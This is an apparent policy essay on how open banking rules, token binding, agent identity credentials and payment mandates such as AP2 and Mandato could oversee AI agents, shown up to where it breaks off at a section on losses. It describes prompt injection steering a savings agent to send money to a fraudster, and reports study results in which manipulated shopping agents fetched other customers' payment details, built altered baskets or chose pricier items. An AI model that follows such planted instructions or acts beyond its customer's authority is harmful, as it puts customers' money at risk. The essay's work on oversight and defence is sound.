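# Mandated interoperability standards as a means of overseeing AI agents

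## How open banking works and how AI agents reach a service

Open banking lets customers allow outside companies to read their bank accounts or start payments from them. The companies connect through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one program to request data or actions from another. In the United Kingdom, the law requires banks to take part. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the field, says open banking has about 17 million users, nearly one adult in three. Governments introduced such rules largely to reduce big banks' control over their customers' data. They also required the outside companies to identify themselves, act with the customer's consent and answer to a regulator.

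Those conditions explain why open banking now comes up in discussions of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in other systems, such as paying or booking, for a person or company. An agent needs access to a bank's or shop's systems, and a regulatory mandate (a legal duty to offer access or follow a standard) could set the method and terms of that access. That might create a chokepoint, where someone can check, record or stop the many interactions that must pass through it.

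A customer with £10,000 in an account that pays almost nothing might ask an agent to move the money somewhere better. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, puts the money in low-interest UK accounts at £300 billion. In the United States, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo has warned that assistants could move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, when the average checking account pays 0.1% (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The account provider, the firm that holds the customer's account and must answer requests, therefore has its own financial reasons to care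 whether the agent can reach the account.

### Login, bank API or agent server

The crudest way for an agent to reach a service is to use the customer's own login. The customer gives the agent a username and password, and it signs in and reads or clicks through the pages meant for people. This practice, called screen scraping, is much older than AI agents and has long been disputed. The agent can do almost anything the customer could, because a password sets no limits on purpose or amount. The North American standards body FDX points out in *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) that the bank may be unable to tell such a session from a human one. If the customer runs the agent on a personal device, there may also be no company to hold responsible for it.

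Some banks do catch these agents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four large US firms (JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab) announced within one week in October 2026 that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, dozens of times a week, not counting any attempts it failed to notice.

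With a bank API, the agent reaches the account through a company that has its own credentials, so the customer doesn't have to share a password. In open banking, that company is a third-party provider, an outside firm approved to access accounts with the customer's consent. In *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), a JPMorgan spokesperson says the bank turns away agents that obtain customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. Muse can also read balances and transactions through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts.

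Through an API, a bank can identify which company is calling, but it may learn little about what is making the decisions there. FDX gives the example of a budgeting firm that used to fetch transactions each night with a fixed script and now has an agent decide which accounts to query and how far back to look. The firm uses the same credentials as before, and the bank sees no difference in the caller.

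The newest way for an agent to reach a service is through a server built for an agent protocol, a shared technical standard for how agents connect to tools, services, payments or other agents. The best-known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, now under the Linux Foundation, that connects AI systems to outside tools and data. A bank's MCP server lists named operations, and the agent can use only those. Anthropic's *Grasshopper Bank* page describes an American bank that offers only six tools, which list accounts, external accounts, documents, products, transactions and scheduled transfers. The Australian bank Up launched an MCP server for ChatGPT and Claude on 30 November 2026, with a switch in the bank's app that cuts the connection. Both servers are read-only, so an agent could tell the savings customer that the money is in the wrong place,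 but the customer would have to move it.

Banks can set different limits on what AI agents may do. *Banks with MCP Servers*, from the directory Open Banking Tracker, lists a trial server at the UK bank Griffin through which agents can open accounts and make payments. Hong describes a middle course at the German bank Scalable Capital, where assistants may place trades that the user approves but cannot make payments or withdraw money.

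These access routes can overlap. An agent may connect to an MCP server that in turn calls an ordinary open banking API, and MCP's own authorisation method is based on OAuth 2.1, which belongs to the same family of standards that open banking uses. However, a legal right underpins access through a UK open banking API, while a bank chooses whether to build an MCP server and what to expose through it. Mills notes that nothing stops a bank from building a server that technically complies but exposes as little as possible.

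### One payment from start to finish

Open banking in Britain is based on two pieces of law. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 give regulated outside firms the right to read a customer's payment account or start payments from it, with the customer's consent. An order from the competition authority in the same year makes the nine largest banks and building societies use shared API standards and pay for a central body, Open Banking Limited, to maintain them, according to the government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026).

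These rights cover only part of the savings errand. If the old account counts as a payment account, they let a provider read it and transfer money out of it. They do not cover opening the new account, and according to Mills the UK has no universal machine-readable catalogue of products that an agent could use to compare rates. Once the new account is open, only the transfer remains. Open Banking UK's *Payment Initiation API Profile* sets out the technical sequence for this, which starts once the provider has its approval.

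1. The third-party provider obtains authorisation or registration from the FCA. It does this once, before it serves any customer.
2. The customer agrees the payment with the provider. The provider connects to the bank and presents its credential, and each side checks the other's identity by means of digital certificates. The bank issues an access token, a digital pass with limited scope and life that lets a program call an API without the customer's password. This first token allows the provider to register a payment request and check on it. It cannot move money.
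3. The provider registers the details of the payment. The bank marks the request as awaiting authorisation and returns an identifier for it.
4. The provider sends the customer to the bank, along with that identifier. The bank authenticates the customer, plays the request back and asks for a decision. The customer can accept or reject the whole request but cannot edit it.
5. If the customer accepts, the bank sends the customer back to the provider with a code, and the provider exchanges the code for a second access token.
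6. The provider uses the second token to check, if it wishes, that the account holds enough money, and then to submit the payment order.
7. The bank returns an identifier for the order, and the provider can follow its status until the bank completes or rejects it.

The bank can refuse at several points. It must reject a request it cannot handle. If a customer fails to log in, the bank sends them back to the provider with an error message and does not issue a second token. Some banks also reject orders that arrive after the day's cut-off time.

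The check in step 4 is the most important. Open Banking UK treats the registered request as the provider's claim to have the customer's consent, and the bank tests that claim by asking the customer directly. The second token's standard scope covers payments in general and has no agreed way to specify one sum on one date, so the consent record supplies that detail. The first token identifies the company making the request, and the second shows that the customer agreed to this payment. The approval is short-lived, and the customer cannot withdraw it for a single payment.

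### Access in return for conditions

This oversight comes from the conditions attached to access, not from the duty to open access itself. The British rule requires banks to serve regulated firms that have the customer's consent. A bank cannot refuse such a firm merely because it dislikes the competition, and in exchange the firm accepts a regulator that can fine it, censure it publicly and seek injunctions against it. A firm whose business depends on this access has good reason to keep to the conditions. If a law instead required banks to accept any program that had a customer's password, agents would move freely, and banks would lose even the power to refuse programs they could not identify.

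The American banks' decisions of October 2026 show roughly the reverse arrangement, in which the banks write the conditions for agents. Bank of America is working out liability rules with agent developers, PYMNTS reports, while JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping tool. There is reason to worry about security. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a bank is refusing an agent for safety or to keep cheap deposits, because the bank behaves the same way in either case. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

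The exchange also fails if the official API is too limited for agents. Open banking permissions assume an app with a fixed purpose, but an agent's need for data changes with each question its user asks. FDX warns that agents may go back to using customers' passwords if the API cannot keep up. Conditions on API access could not be used to oversee agents that did this.

Rigby and Sharma (2024), in *Open Banking*, raise a more basic objection to interoperability mandates in general. They argue that a duty to open access will mostly benefit the firms that already dominate a concentrated market, unless efforts to break up that market come first. But they concede that gatekeepers can be easier to hold accountable, since there are fewer of them to watch. For agent oversight, the concession may matter more than the objection, because someone supervising agents would rather have a few well-guarded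 ways into the market than the many a competition authority would like.

Such an overseer wants to know who is acting, see what was done and be able to stop it. The bank is the obvious candidate because it handles every request and can refuse one immediately, but it sees only its own part of the process. In the savings case, the old bank sees £10,000 leave and the new bank sees it arrive, but neither sees the comparison that led to the agent's choice. The old bank would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be policing a competitor for its own deposits.

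A standards body decides which details a request must include, and therefore what anyone can find out afterwards. But writing a standard doesn't let it see each payment or punish firms that misbehave.

A regulator can monitor the whole market and decide who may enter it, but it depends on records that others keep. It would currently have little information about agents. Mills reports that the UK has no registry of agent operators, the companies or people that run agents and can be held responsible for them. He expects regulators to continue to see only the agent activity that payment schemes and platforms choose to disclose. British open banking divides the work among three parties. The standards body writes the request format, the bank checks each request, and the regulator decides which firms may send them. An agent regime could copy that division, provided each party had reliable information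 to check.

### Approval long before the action

Open banking's designers assumed that a person would be at the bank's approval page, looking at a particular payment. FDX describes this assumption as a session that a human starts, with a clear beginning and end. The assumption doesn't hold for an agent. Suppose the savings customer gives an agent a broader instruction in January, to keep their money in the best account it can find. In March a rival bank raises its rate and the agent is ready to move the money, but the customer is asleep or has forgotten the instruction.

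One answer is to bring the customer back to the approval page every time. That preserves step 4 but removes most of the reason for having an agent, and people who face constant prompts tend to stop reading them. Another is to let the agent approve access on the customer's behalf. FDX illustrates the problem with an assistant that renews a budgeting app's access after a year and, six months later, lets the app see investment accounts as well. In this example, three years pass after the original instruction without anyone consulting the customer.

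The remaining option is for the customer to grant limited authority in advance and for each bank to check it when the agent acts. Mills's test is whether the agent's action can "be shown to fall within a valid, live and ...". The action may come hours, days or weeks after the grant and may involve several firms, each of which would need to verify the same authority without contacting the customer again. The UK has no standard framework for this across financial services. The closest measure in preparation is a right of access for variable recurring payments, on which the government is consulting. One version in the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* would require a bank to let a provider set up a standing authority for a series of payments that the provider then starts. This would allow for the delay between grant and action but would still tie the authority to one provider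 and one bank, whereas the savings agent may need to close a deal with a bank the customer had never heard of when granting the authority.

Unclear liability could lead banks to keep the approval page even if the technical problem is solved. Mills argues that a bank that cannot tell who will bear a loss caused by someone else's agent will probably require the customer to confirm each step with it directly, whatever the customer authorised beforehand. Bank of America already wants a human to approve money leaving an account, at least until it has settled who pays for an agent's mistakes.

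## Identifying the agent and the company behind it

A bank that receives a payment request has to know who sent it before it can judge whether the customer authorised it. Open banking establishes this through a series of checks, starting with a regulator's licence and ending with a cryptographic test on every API call. The savings customer's provider would have to pass all of them before it could register a payment.

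### From a licence to a signed request

The regulator authorises or registers the company and lists it in a public register under a reference number. The company must then prove to a bank's computers that it is the one listed. It does this with a digital certificate, a signed file that links a public key to a named holder. The holder keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to sign messages or set up secure connections.

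In the EU, the certificate comes from an issuer that national authorities supervise under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. The rules on payment firms, in *Chapter V Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication*, allow either an electronic seal certificate, which a company uses to sign data in its own name, or a website authentication certificate, which identifies the company when it connects. Both must include the company's authorisation number, its regulator's name and its permitted roles, such as reading accounts or starting payments. If a company is permitted only to read accounts, a bank can therefore tell from the certificate that it should not be sending payment orders.

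Britain widened the choice of certificates after Brexit. Under the FCA's *Article 34 Certificates*, banks must accept eIDAS certificates and at least one alternative from an independent issuer. That issuer has to verify the company's name, company number and main place of business. The alternative certificate need not list the company's roles, so the bank must check separately, without obstructing the company, that it has permission for the service.

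UK providers can obtain such certificates through the Open Banking Directory, a database of banks, providers and their software. Open Banking Limited, which runs the directory, checks each applicant's permissions and says enrolment can take a few weeks. Open Banking's *Directory 2.0 Technical Overview v1.7* (2024) names the FCA's register as the primary source for UK entries. The directory holds a record of each app that a provider connects to banks. Its own certificates contain one identifier for the organisation and one for the app. It can also issue a signed copy of the app's record, called a software statement, for the provider to show to banks.

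The provider sends that statement to each bank it wants to reach, and the bank's system automatically registers the provider as a client. The bank relies on the certificate and the statement, according to Open Banking's *Dynamic Client Registration (DCR)*. Open Banking's *Dynamic Client Registration v3.4* requires both sides to present certificates at every stage of registration. The bank and the provider don't need to negotiate a contract, because the bank trusts the directory's signature and the directory relies on the FCA.

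The remaining problem is theft. With an ordinary access token, anyone who copies it can use it. FAPI, a security profile from the non-profit OpenID Foundation, closes this gap by binding each token to the company that received it. Fett, Tonge and Heenan (2025), in *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile*, allow two methods:

- With mutual TLS, the bank links the token to the provider's certificate and accepts it only over a connection that uses the same certificate.
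- With DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the provider signs each request with a private key, and the bank checks the signature against the public key linked to the token.

Either way, a thief who finds a token in a log file cannot use it without the private key. The bank must also check on each call that the token has not expired or been revoked. Researchers have proved that the design meets its security goals against a defined set of attackers. Version 2.0 became final in February 2025, but the UK directory's documentation still cites an earlier version.

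Each stage copies information from the one before, and copies go out of date. In non-binding replies to industry questions, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2019) addressed the concern that a company's certificate might still work after its regulator had withdrawn its licence. It told banks that the law requires them to rely only on the certificate, though they may also check the registers if this does not delay customers. Some registers are also copies. The EBA's *Register of payment and electronic money institutions under PSD2* reproduces information from national authorities, which are responsible for its accuracy.

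### Customer, operator, software and running instance

When an agent sends the request, "who sent it?" has four possible answers, and open banking was built to give two of them.

| Identity | In the savings example | What a UK bank can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The person with £10,000 | The customer logs in at the bank and approves the request |
| Agent operator | The company offering the savings agent | Its registration number, certificate and possession of the matching key |
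| Agent software or model version | The AI model, instructions and tools in use that week | The number of a registered app, but not the code or model behind it |
| Running instance | The copy of the program that sent this request | Very little, since many copies can share the company's keys |

The app's record gives the bank some information about the software, but less than it appears to. The directory prevents a provider from changing most of the record after it is created, but the record only describes the app and contains no fingerprint of its code. A provider could therefore make the same switch as FDX's budgeting firm, from a fixed script to an agent, and keep its record and certificate.

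*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from the agent that a company builds by adding instructions, tools and credentials to it. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently. One agent can also run as thousands of simultaneous copies, each with its own recent history and perhaps its own problems.

European regulators have already faced a similar question in payments law, where an "agent" is a person or firm that acts for a licensed provider. Industry members asked the European Banking Authority whether banks had to identify these agents as well as the provider, and it replied that they did not. The certificate must identify the provider, which remains fully responsible for its agents and contractors. Some API standards let a provider declare that an agent is acting for it, but the declaration is optional.

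The same approach would suit many AI agents. If a licensed company runs the savings agent and is responsible for what it does, the old bank doesn't need to know which model chose the new account. A market-wide supervisor has a harder job because, as Mills warns, a change in a widely used model could affect many firms at once while each sees only a faint sign of it. To connect bad transfers at five providers to one faulty update, the FCA would need the model version as well as the five company names. It could ask providers to register agent-driven services as separate apps and to declare the model behind each one. Banks could then distinguish agent traffic from the rest, but they would have to trust the provider about the model.

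### Credentials built for agents

MCP started with no authentication. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes how MCP's developers later adopted OAuth 2.1 and dynamic client registration, which lets any client register itself with a server. The British method has the same name, but a British bank expects a signed statement from a trusted directory, while an open MCP server may accept anyone. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The server can recognise a returning client and still have no record of whose it is.

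Web Bot Auth, a specification developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), addresses the similar problem of identifying automated visitors to websites. The operator publishes its public keys under its own web domain, and its software signs parts of each request, including the destination site and the signature's expiry time. A site that checks the signature can tell that the request came from someone with a key belonging to that domain. Nobody has to vouch for the domain's owner, though a site or its security supplier can keep a list of operators it trusts. The signature does not show which model is running, which customer it serves, or whether the operator is competent or honest.

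Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature for shopping. The agent signs a short-lived message tied to a particular merchant and page, with a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. It can also attach details that help the merchant recognise the customer. Visa vouches for the agent by approving it and making its key available to merchants. This is closer to open banking's directory than to a self-published key, but a card company rather than a public authority sets the entry conditions. The merchant still has no proof of the agent's model version or of what the agent read before it decided to buy.

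Mills divides the agent identity systems now under development into two families, such payment schemes and systems for companies' internal software. The two families do not interoperate, and not all the schemes within each family work with one another. A bank might therefore be unable to identify a savings agent even if every shop accepts its credential.

Agents that deal with other agents can use A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, skills and login requirements. The publisher may sign the card to show that nobody has altered it since. But the publisher also writes the card, and as Otsuka and colleagues point out, no outside party confirms the model's origin or the agent's behaviour, so a dishonest operator can publish false information.

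Verifiable credentials add that outside party, an issuer that signs a statement about the agent, such as "this company operates it". The agent presents the statement to anyone who needs it, and the recipient checks the signature without contacting the issuer each time. The software company Indicio already issues such credentials to agents, and a specification called MCP-I extends the idea to MCP. A credential's value depends on its issuer, but the format doesn't specify which issuers to trust, so each recipient has to decide. A bank could reasonably trust a statement signed by the FCA, but a statement an unknown operator signs about itself adds little to an agent card.

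None of these four identifies the running copy. Companies do that with SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside their own systems. Before issuing a short-lived credential, the system checks properties of the program that asked for it, such as the machine account it runs under and the exact software package it was started from. The payments company Block uses this in production. The credential distinguishes one copy from another, but it doesn't show what instructions a copy has picked up since it started.

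Some proposals combine several identity checks in one system. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the place where the agent runs. With separate signatures, an attacker who took over the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the original. The paper reports no performance tests or real-world use. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that checks the owner's biometrics, records the link between owner and agent on a blockchain, and produces a mathematical proof that the agent is running the registered program. A recipient can check the proof in milliseconds.

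Tying an agent's identity to its exact software is difficult in practice. Otsuka and colleagues describe one scheme in which any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models in well under a year, so an operator that kept up with them would frequently need new credentials. An operator that rents its model from another company has no access to the model's internal parameters, so it would have to rely on the supplier to say which version had answered.

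### The 2026 review of standards

Researchers have not yet found a single standard that covers an agent's identity from issue to retirement. For their April 2026 review, Otsuka and colleagues examined about 80 academic papers, standards, regulations and industry reports, mostly from 2024 onwards. They then graded ten documents on how each handled authentication, authorisation and delegation, the issue and portability of credentials, and governance.

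Of the ten standards and documents assessed, only the SPIFFE family was rated "available", meaning ready for production, and it covers identity but not authorisation. OAuth 2.0, MCP, A2A, the OpenID Foundation's work on agents and an IETF draft called AIMS were all rated "partial". SAML, an older standard for corporate logins, failed because it was designed for a person using a browser. A concept paper from the US standards agency NIST and a list of agent risks from the security group OWASP offered direction but no identity system to build. The EU's digital wallet law was designed for citizens.

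The grades are the reviewers' own judgements, and they gave the wallet law a label that is not among the five verdicts they define. They also left FAPI, Web Bot Auth and Visa's protocol out of the ten. Still, the drafts support the general finding. AIMS is the most ambitious attempt to combine existing standards for agents, and its section on security considerations contained only the words "TODO Security".

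The lack of a single standard matters less than it might seem, because open banking works without one. Its licences come from payments law, its European certificates from eIDAS, its app records from a directory and its token binding from FAPI. These work together because the law specifies whose approval counts and obliges banks to accept it. For the simple case of one company running one agent, most of the technical parts already exist, but there is no authority whose approval every bank and shop has to recognise. Longer chains, in which one agent delegates work to another, also have a technical gap, because no production-ready standard lets a bank trace the final request back to the person who started it.

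### What a valid credential leaves open

A credential does not guarantee that anyone has control of the agent carrying it. Suppose the savings agent reads a comparison website on which a fraudster has hidden an instruction to send the £10,000 to a particular account. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models do not reliably separate their owner's instructions from text they come across. If the agent follows the instruction, the bank's identity checks will all pass, because the operator has a licence, the certificate is current, the token is bound to the right key and the signature is fresh. FAPI would stop a thief from using a stolen token, but this attack doesn't involve one. If the bank accepts the agent's standing authority in place of the customer's approval, the money may be gone by morning.

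Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a valid credential is necessary but not sufficient. Secure hardware can prove that an agent is running the registered code, but the hijacked savings agent is running that code too. An agent can also install malicious or insecure add-ons and keep its credential. Zou and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 824 malicious "skills", which are packaged abilities for agents, and a finding by the technology company Cisco that 26% of the skills it analysed had security weaknesses.

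Many organisations do not identify their agents even this well. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When several agents share a key, a company investigating an incident may be unable to tell which of them caused it.

Identifying the operator is still useful because it shows who can be held responsible for a loss. The bank can complain to the operator, the customer can claim against it and the FCA can ask why its agent followed instructions from a website. An operator that expects this has a reason to test its agent beforehand. This only works if the operator can be found and has something to lose, such as a licence. A signature linked to a web domain registered last week meets neither condition. Even with identification, controlling what the agent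 does in the moment requires limits on its authority, checks on unusual payments and a quick way to cut it off.

### Agents with no company behind them

All of this works only if the agent has an operator that a regulator can license. But a customer can download an open-source agent and run it on a laptop at home. Zou and colleagues cite a count of more than 30,000 copies of one such agent, OpenClaw, reachable from the internet. The laptop's owner has no authorisation number to put in a certificate and cannot enrol in the directory as a provider.

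The technology is a smaller obstacle than the licence. FAPI excludes "public clients", programs that cannot store a secret securely, because Fett and colleagues know of no way to make them equally safe. An app that ships with the same key for every user is a public client. However, FAPI allows software on a customer's own device if it can protect its own credentials, so a home agent with a unique key could in principle qualify.

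A licensed provider could act as a gateway and let home agents connect through its credentials. The bank could then hold the provider responsible, but the provider would be answering for software it did not write and could not inspect, so it would presumably charge for the risk or impose strict limits. Alternatively, the law could treat the customer as the operator. Lin and colleagues argue for binding each agent to a person or organisation that bears liability, and Mills sees a need to link agent identities to people's digital identities. This would tell the bank who the customer is, but it would be much less useful as a deterrent, because a person whose agent has emptied their own account has already suffered the penalty, and few individuals could compensate anyone else for a large loss.

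Otsuka and colleagues expect that refusing these agents would backfire on banks. They describe employees who, when company systems shut out their useful but unregistered agents, move them to channels that nobody monitors. They also argue that strict requirements favour organisations with the staff to manage credentials, which are not necessarily the trustworthy ones. They argue from incentives and don't count how many users make the switch. The argument is more convincing for banking than for most fields, because customers can easily get around a refusal by giving the agent the password they already have.

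### The privacy objection

A universal identifier for agents could let companies track the agents' owners. If the savings customer's agent showed the same credential to banks, pharmacies, newspapers and dating sites, those services could combine their records into a detailed account of the customer's life, including errands people now run anonymously.

One reply is that the identifier can belong to the company. When a provider with a million customers connects to a bank, it uses the same certificate for all of them, so the certificate reveals nothing about any one person. Open banking has worked this way from the start. This approach doesn't work for home agents, because each one usually serves one person, and it works less well if overseers also want to identify each running copy.

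A zero-knowledge proof can let an agent show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the details, while preventing two services from matching their records. Lin and colleagues apply this idea to people. An approved institution verifies a customer's identity, and the customer can later prove that this happened without giving a name. Their design also shows how easily records can become linkable again, because it publishes the connection between each user's record and that user's agents on a blockchain, where anyone can look it up.

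Otsuka and colleagues raise a problem that better cryptography would not solve. Even if a proof hides everything in the credential, each check leaves a record of when it happened and which service requested it, and enough of these records reveal a pattern of behaviour. Investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, while privacy depends on keeping those events separate. The reviewers found no framework that allows such investigations and also protects privacy.

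They suggest research into demanding strong credentials only where the risk is high. Requiring them for a bank transfer sacrifices little privacy, because the bank already knows whose account it is and the law already requires it to keep records. An agent comparing savings rates on public web pages can do little harm, and requiring it to identify itself would create a new record of its owner's interests.

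## Proving what the customer authorised

A bank that knows which company sent a request must still check whether the customer agreed to it. Open banking's approval page can't prove this when an agent acts weeks later, so the bank needs other proof. British banks already support standing payment permissions with limits, and newer agent protocols add signed statements of what an agent may do.

### Consent and strong authentication

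When a provider wants to read an account, its request lists the kinds of data it needs, such as balances or transactions. It can also give a date range and an expiry time for access. The bank shows the customer this list, and the customer chooses which accounts to share. As with payments, the consent record, not the access token, holds these details.

Access to data can last for years, but under FCA rules the provider must ask the customer to reconfirm it every 90 days. Since 2022 customers have been able to do this in the provider's app without logging in at the bank again, so the bank no longer takes part in the renewal. An agent that controls the customer's phone could therefore renew access the customer had forgotten about.

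At the bank's approval page, the customer must pass strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs out of three kinds: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the check is also tied to a specific amount and payee, so approval of £90 to one account cannot release £900 to another.

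An agent has no fingerprint. It could hold the customer's password and read the codes sent to their phone, but this would prove only that the agent had both, and the check is meant to show that the customer is present. The savings customer cannot supply the proofs in advance either, because nobody knows in January the amount or destination of the transfer the agent will make in March.

*Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, suggests giving the agent a token that records the customer's earlier authentication and limits what the agent can do and for how long. Firms may need to ask regulators whether this would comply, because no current UK or EU rule explicitly provides for authentication that a human does not start. According to the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, the UK government will begin revoking the detailed authentication requirements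 so that the FCA can write broader ones, because the present rules reduced fraud but made paying more cumbersome. The FCA could use the new rules to say when an earlier authentication counts for a later payment.

### A standing permission with limits

The variable recurring payment is the closest thing in British open banking to an agent's standing authority. The customer authenticates once and approves limits, typically a maximum for each payment and another for each period. The provider then decides when and how much to pay, and the bank checks each request against the limits without contacting the customer.

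The nine largest banks must offer this free for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. The savings errand qualifies once the new account is open. Other uses began in 2026 under a commercial scheme that lets banks charge for access.

Suppose the savings customer sets limits of £100 a payment and £300 a calendar month. In April the agent makes four requests:

| Request | April total if the bank pays | Result |
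|---|---|---|
| £90 | £90 | Paid |
| £100 | £190 | Paid |
| £95 | £285 | Paid |
| £40 | £325 | Refused, because it exceeds the monthly limit by £25 |

The £40 request is well below the limit for one payment, so the bank can catch it only by keeping a running total. That total covers only one permission, so if the customer gives a second provider the same limits, the two providers can together move £600 a month without either breaking a rule.

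On 1 May the total returns to zero. The current account holds £740, and £700 of rent is due the next morning. The agent moves £100 into savings, which leaves £640, and the rent payment fails. The transfer was within both limits and went to the right account, but the customer wanted to save only spare money, and £60 of this was needed for the rent. A rule that the balance must stay above £700 would have prevented this mistake, but the customer would have had to think of it beforehand, and the next mistake might need a different rule.

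### How AP2 authorises a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in 2025, applies similar limits to shopping. It uses digitally signed statements of what an agent may do, called "mandates". One mandate covers the items and goes to the shop, while another covers the payment and goes to the firms that handle the money. Each can be "open", meaning it sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, or "closed", meaning it approves one particular purchase.

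Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the customer is away. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes once the price falls below £100. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts open authorisations containing the limits and its own public key, so that no other program can use them.
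2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the limits to the customer. If the customer approves, the authorisations are signed with the customer's own credential or with a key belonging to a trusted agent company.
3. The agent finds the shoes, and the shop signs a statement of the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed authorisations with its own key. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the shop's statement, so nobody can transfer the approval to another basket.
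5. The shop checks that the purchase matches the basket it signed and the customer's limits on items. The firm that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the limits on payment and releases a payment credential only if the purchase meets them.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this purchase and takes the payment.

If the shop or the wallet finds a mismatch, it must return a receipt that states the error, and the purchase stops. When the customer is present, they see the finished basket and approve it directly, so the purchase doesn't need open authorisations.

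Step 2 is quite different from open banking, where the bank itself asks the customer for approval. In AP2, the company that runs the agent may also run the approval screen and hold the signing key. When it does, a shop or wallet that accepts the signature is trusting that company's word that the customer agreed.

The limits resemble those on variable recurring payments. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists a range of amounts for each payment, a total budget, permitted payees, acceptable items and dates. To apply the budget, the checker adds each request to what the agent has already spent, as the bank did in April. But an AP2 budget covers the whole authorisation and does not reset, so a customer who wanted £300 a month would need a new authorisation for May. AP2 started with card payments, and support for bank transfers is still planned.

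The AP2 specification assumes that prompt injection can't be reliably prevented, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. It is not entirely consistent about this, because it also relies on the agent not to use one authorisation for two purchases at once. It tells the agent to wait for a rejection before trying again, and payment firms may refuse overlapping requests but don't have to.

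### Mandato's check on every tool call

AP2 covers only purchases. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed authorisation for anything an agent does through MCP, from making a payment to changing a record. The name comes from the Italian contract under which one person acts for another.

The person or organisation that grants the authority signs a document identifying them and the agent, including the agent's model version. The document also sets how long the authority lasts and lists grants. Each grant names a tool, restricts the inputs the agent can give it and may set a quota. It also specifies whether a request that fits the grant should go ahead automatically, wait for a human or be refused.

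A proxy, which is a program placed between the agent and its tools, checks every request. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot go around it. No language model takes part in the decision, which follows a fixed rule:

- If the request fits a grant marked as automatic, the proxy permits it.
- If it fits only a grant that needs confirmation, the proxy holds it and asks a human, showing them the request beside the relevant clause.
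- In all other cases the proxy refuses, including when the authority has expired or the signature does not check out.

The proxy would refuse April's £40 request if the customer's only grant were an automatic one for transfers of up to £100, with a quota of £300 a month. The customer could add a second grant for the same transfers that has no quota but requires confirmation, and the proxy would then prompt them to confirm the £40 transfer. In open banking, the provider could get much the same result by starting an ordinary single payment, which would take the customer back to the bank's approval page.

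Mandato also covers delegation between agents, which AP2's current specification leaves out. An agent can pass on only part of its authority, under conditions at least as strict as its own, and the delegated authority must expire no later than the agent's own. The proxy checks every signature in the delegation chain, so it can trace a request back to the person who first granted the authority.

This design best suits a company that wants to control its own agents. A bank dealing with a stranger's agent would have to run the proxy itself or trust whoever ran it.

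### Valid signatures on unwanted purchases

Mandato is still being built and has no test results. One of Racioppi's targets is that 95% of automatic decisions should add a delay of no more than 5% of a tool's median running time. He accepts that a request can satisfy every condition and still be a bad idea.

Researchers have tested AP2, with discouraging results. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied honest customers whose agents read product listings written by a dishonest seller. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run on by default, and tried three kinds of attack:

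- In 90% of attempts, the agent fetched another customer's payment details.
- In 56%, it put together a validly signed basket that did not match what the customer had been shown.
- In 73.3%, it chose a more expensive item from those on display.

Switching to a stronger model does not reliably solve the problem. The attack that steered agents towards a more expensive item worked on all 17 Google models tested, although it worked only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company. Louck and colleagues conclude that developers can probably train models to resist the attack, but that a buyer cannot check whether an agent's model resists it.

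The sample agent in these tests left AP2's field for limits empty, so the results don't show how much a well-chosen limit would help. A price cap would have limited the loss, but it would not have stopped the agent from choosing the more expensive of two items if both were under the cap. The same weakness allowed the May transfer.

The researchers also built a defence and released it with a set of 1,544 test scenarios. The defence ties each request for payment details to the session that made it, and each item in the basket to the listing the customer saw. These checks blocked the theft of payment details and the altered baskets without stopping any legitimate purchases. A more expensive item that the shop really did display would pass them, so the defence also asks the customer to confirm any spending that their instructions did not cover.

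Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses across the whole AP2 protocol. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of setting up the protocol. Because they could find no complete public deployment to test, they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They similarly concluded that a valid signature does not show that the purchase is what the customer wanted if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand.

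### Who bears the loss

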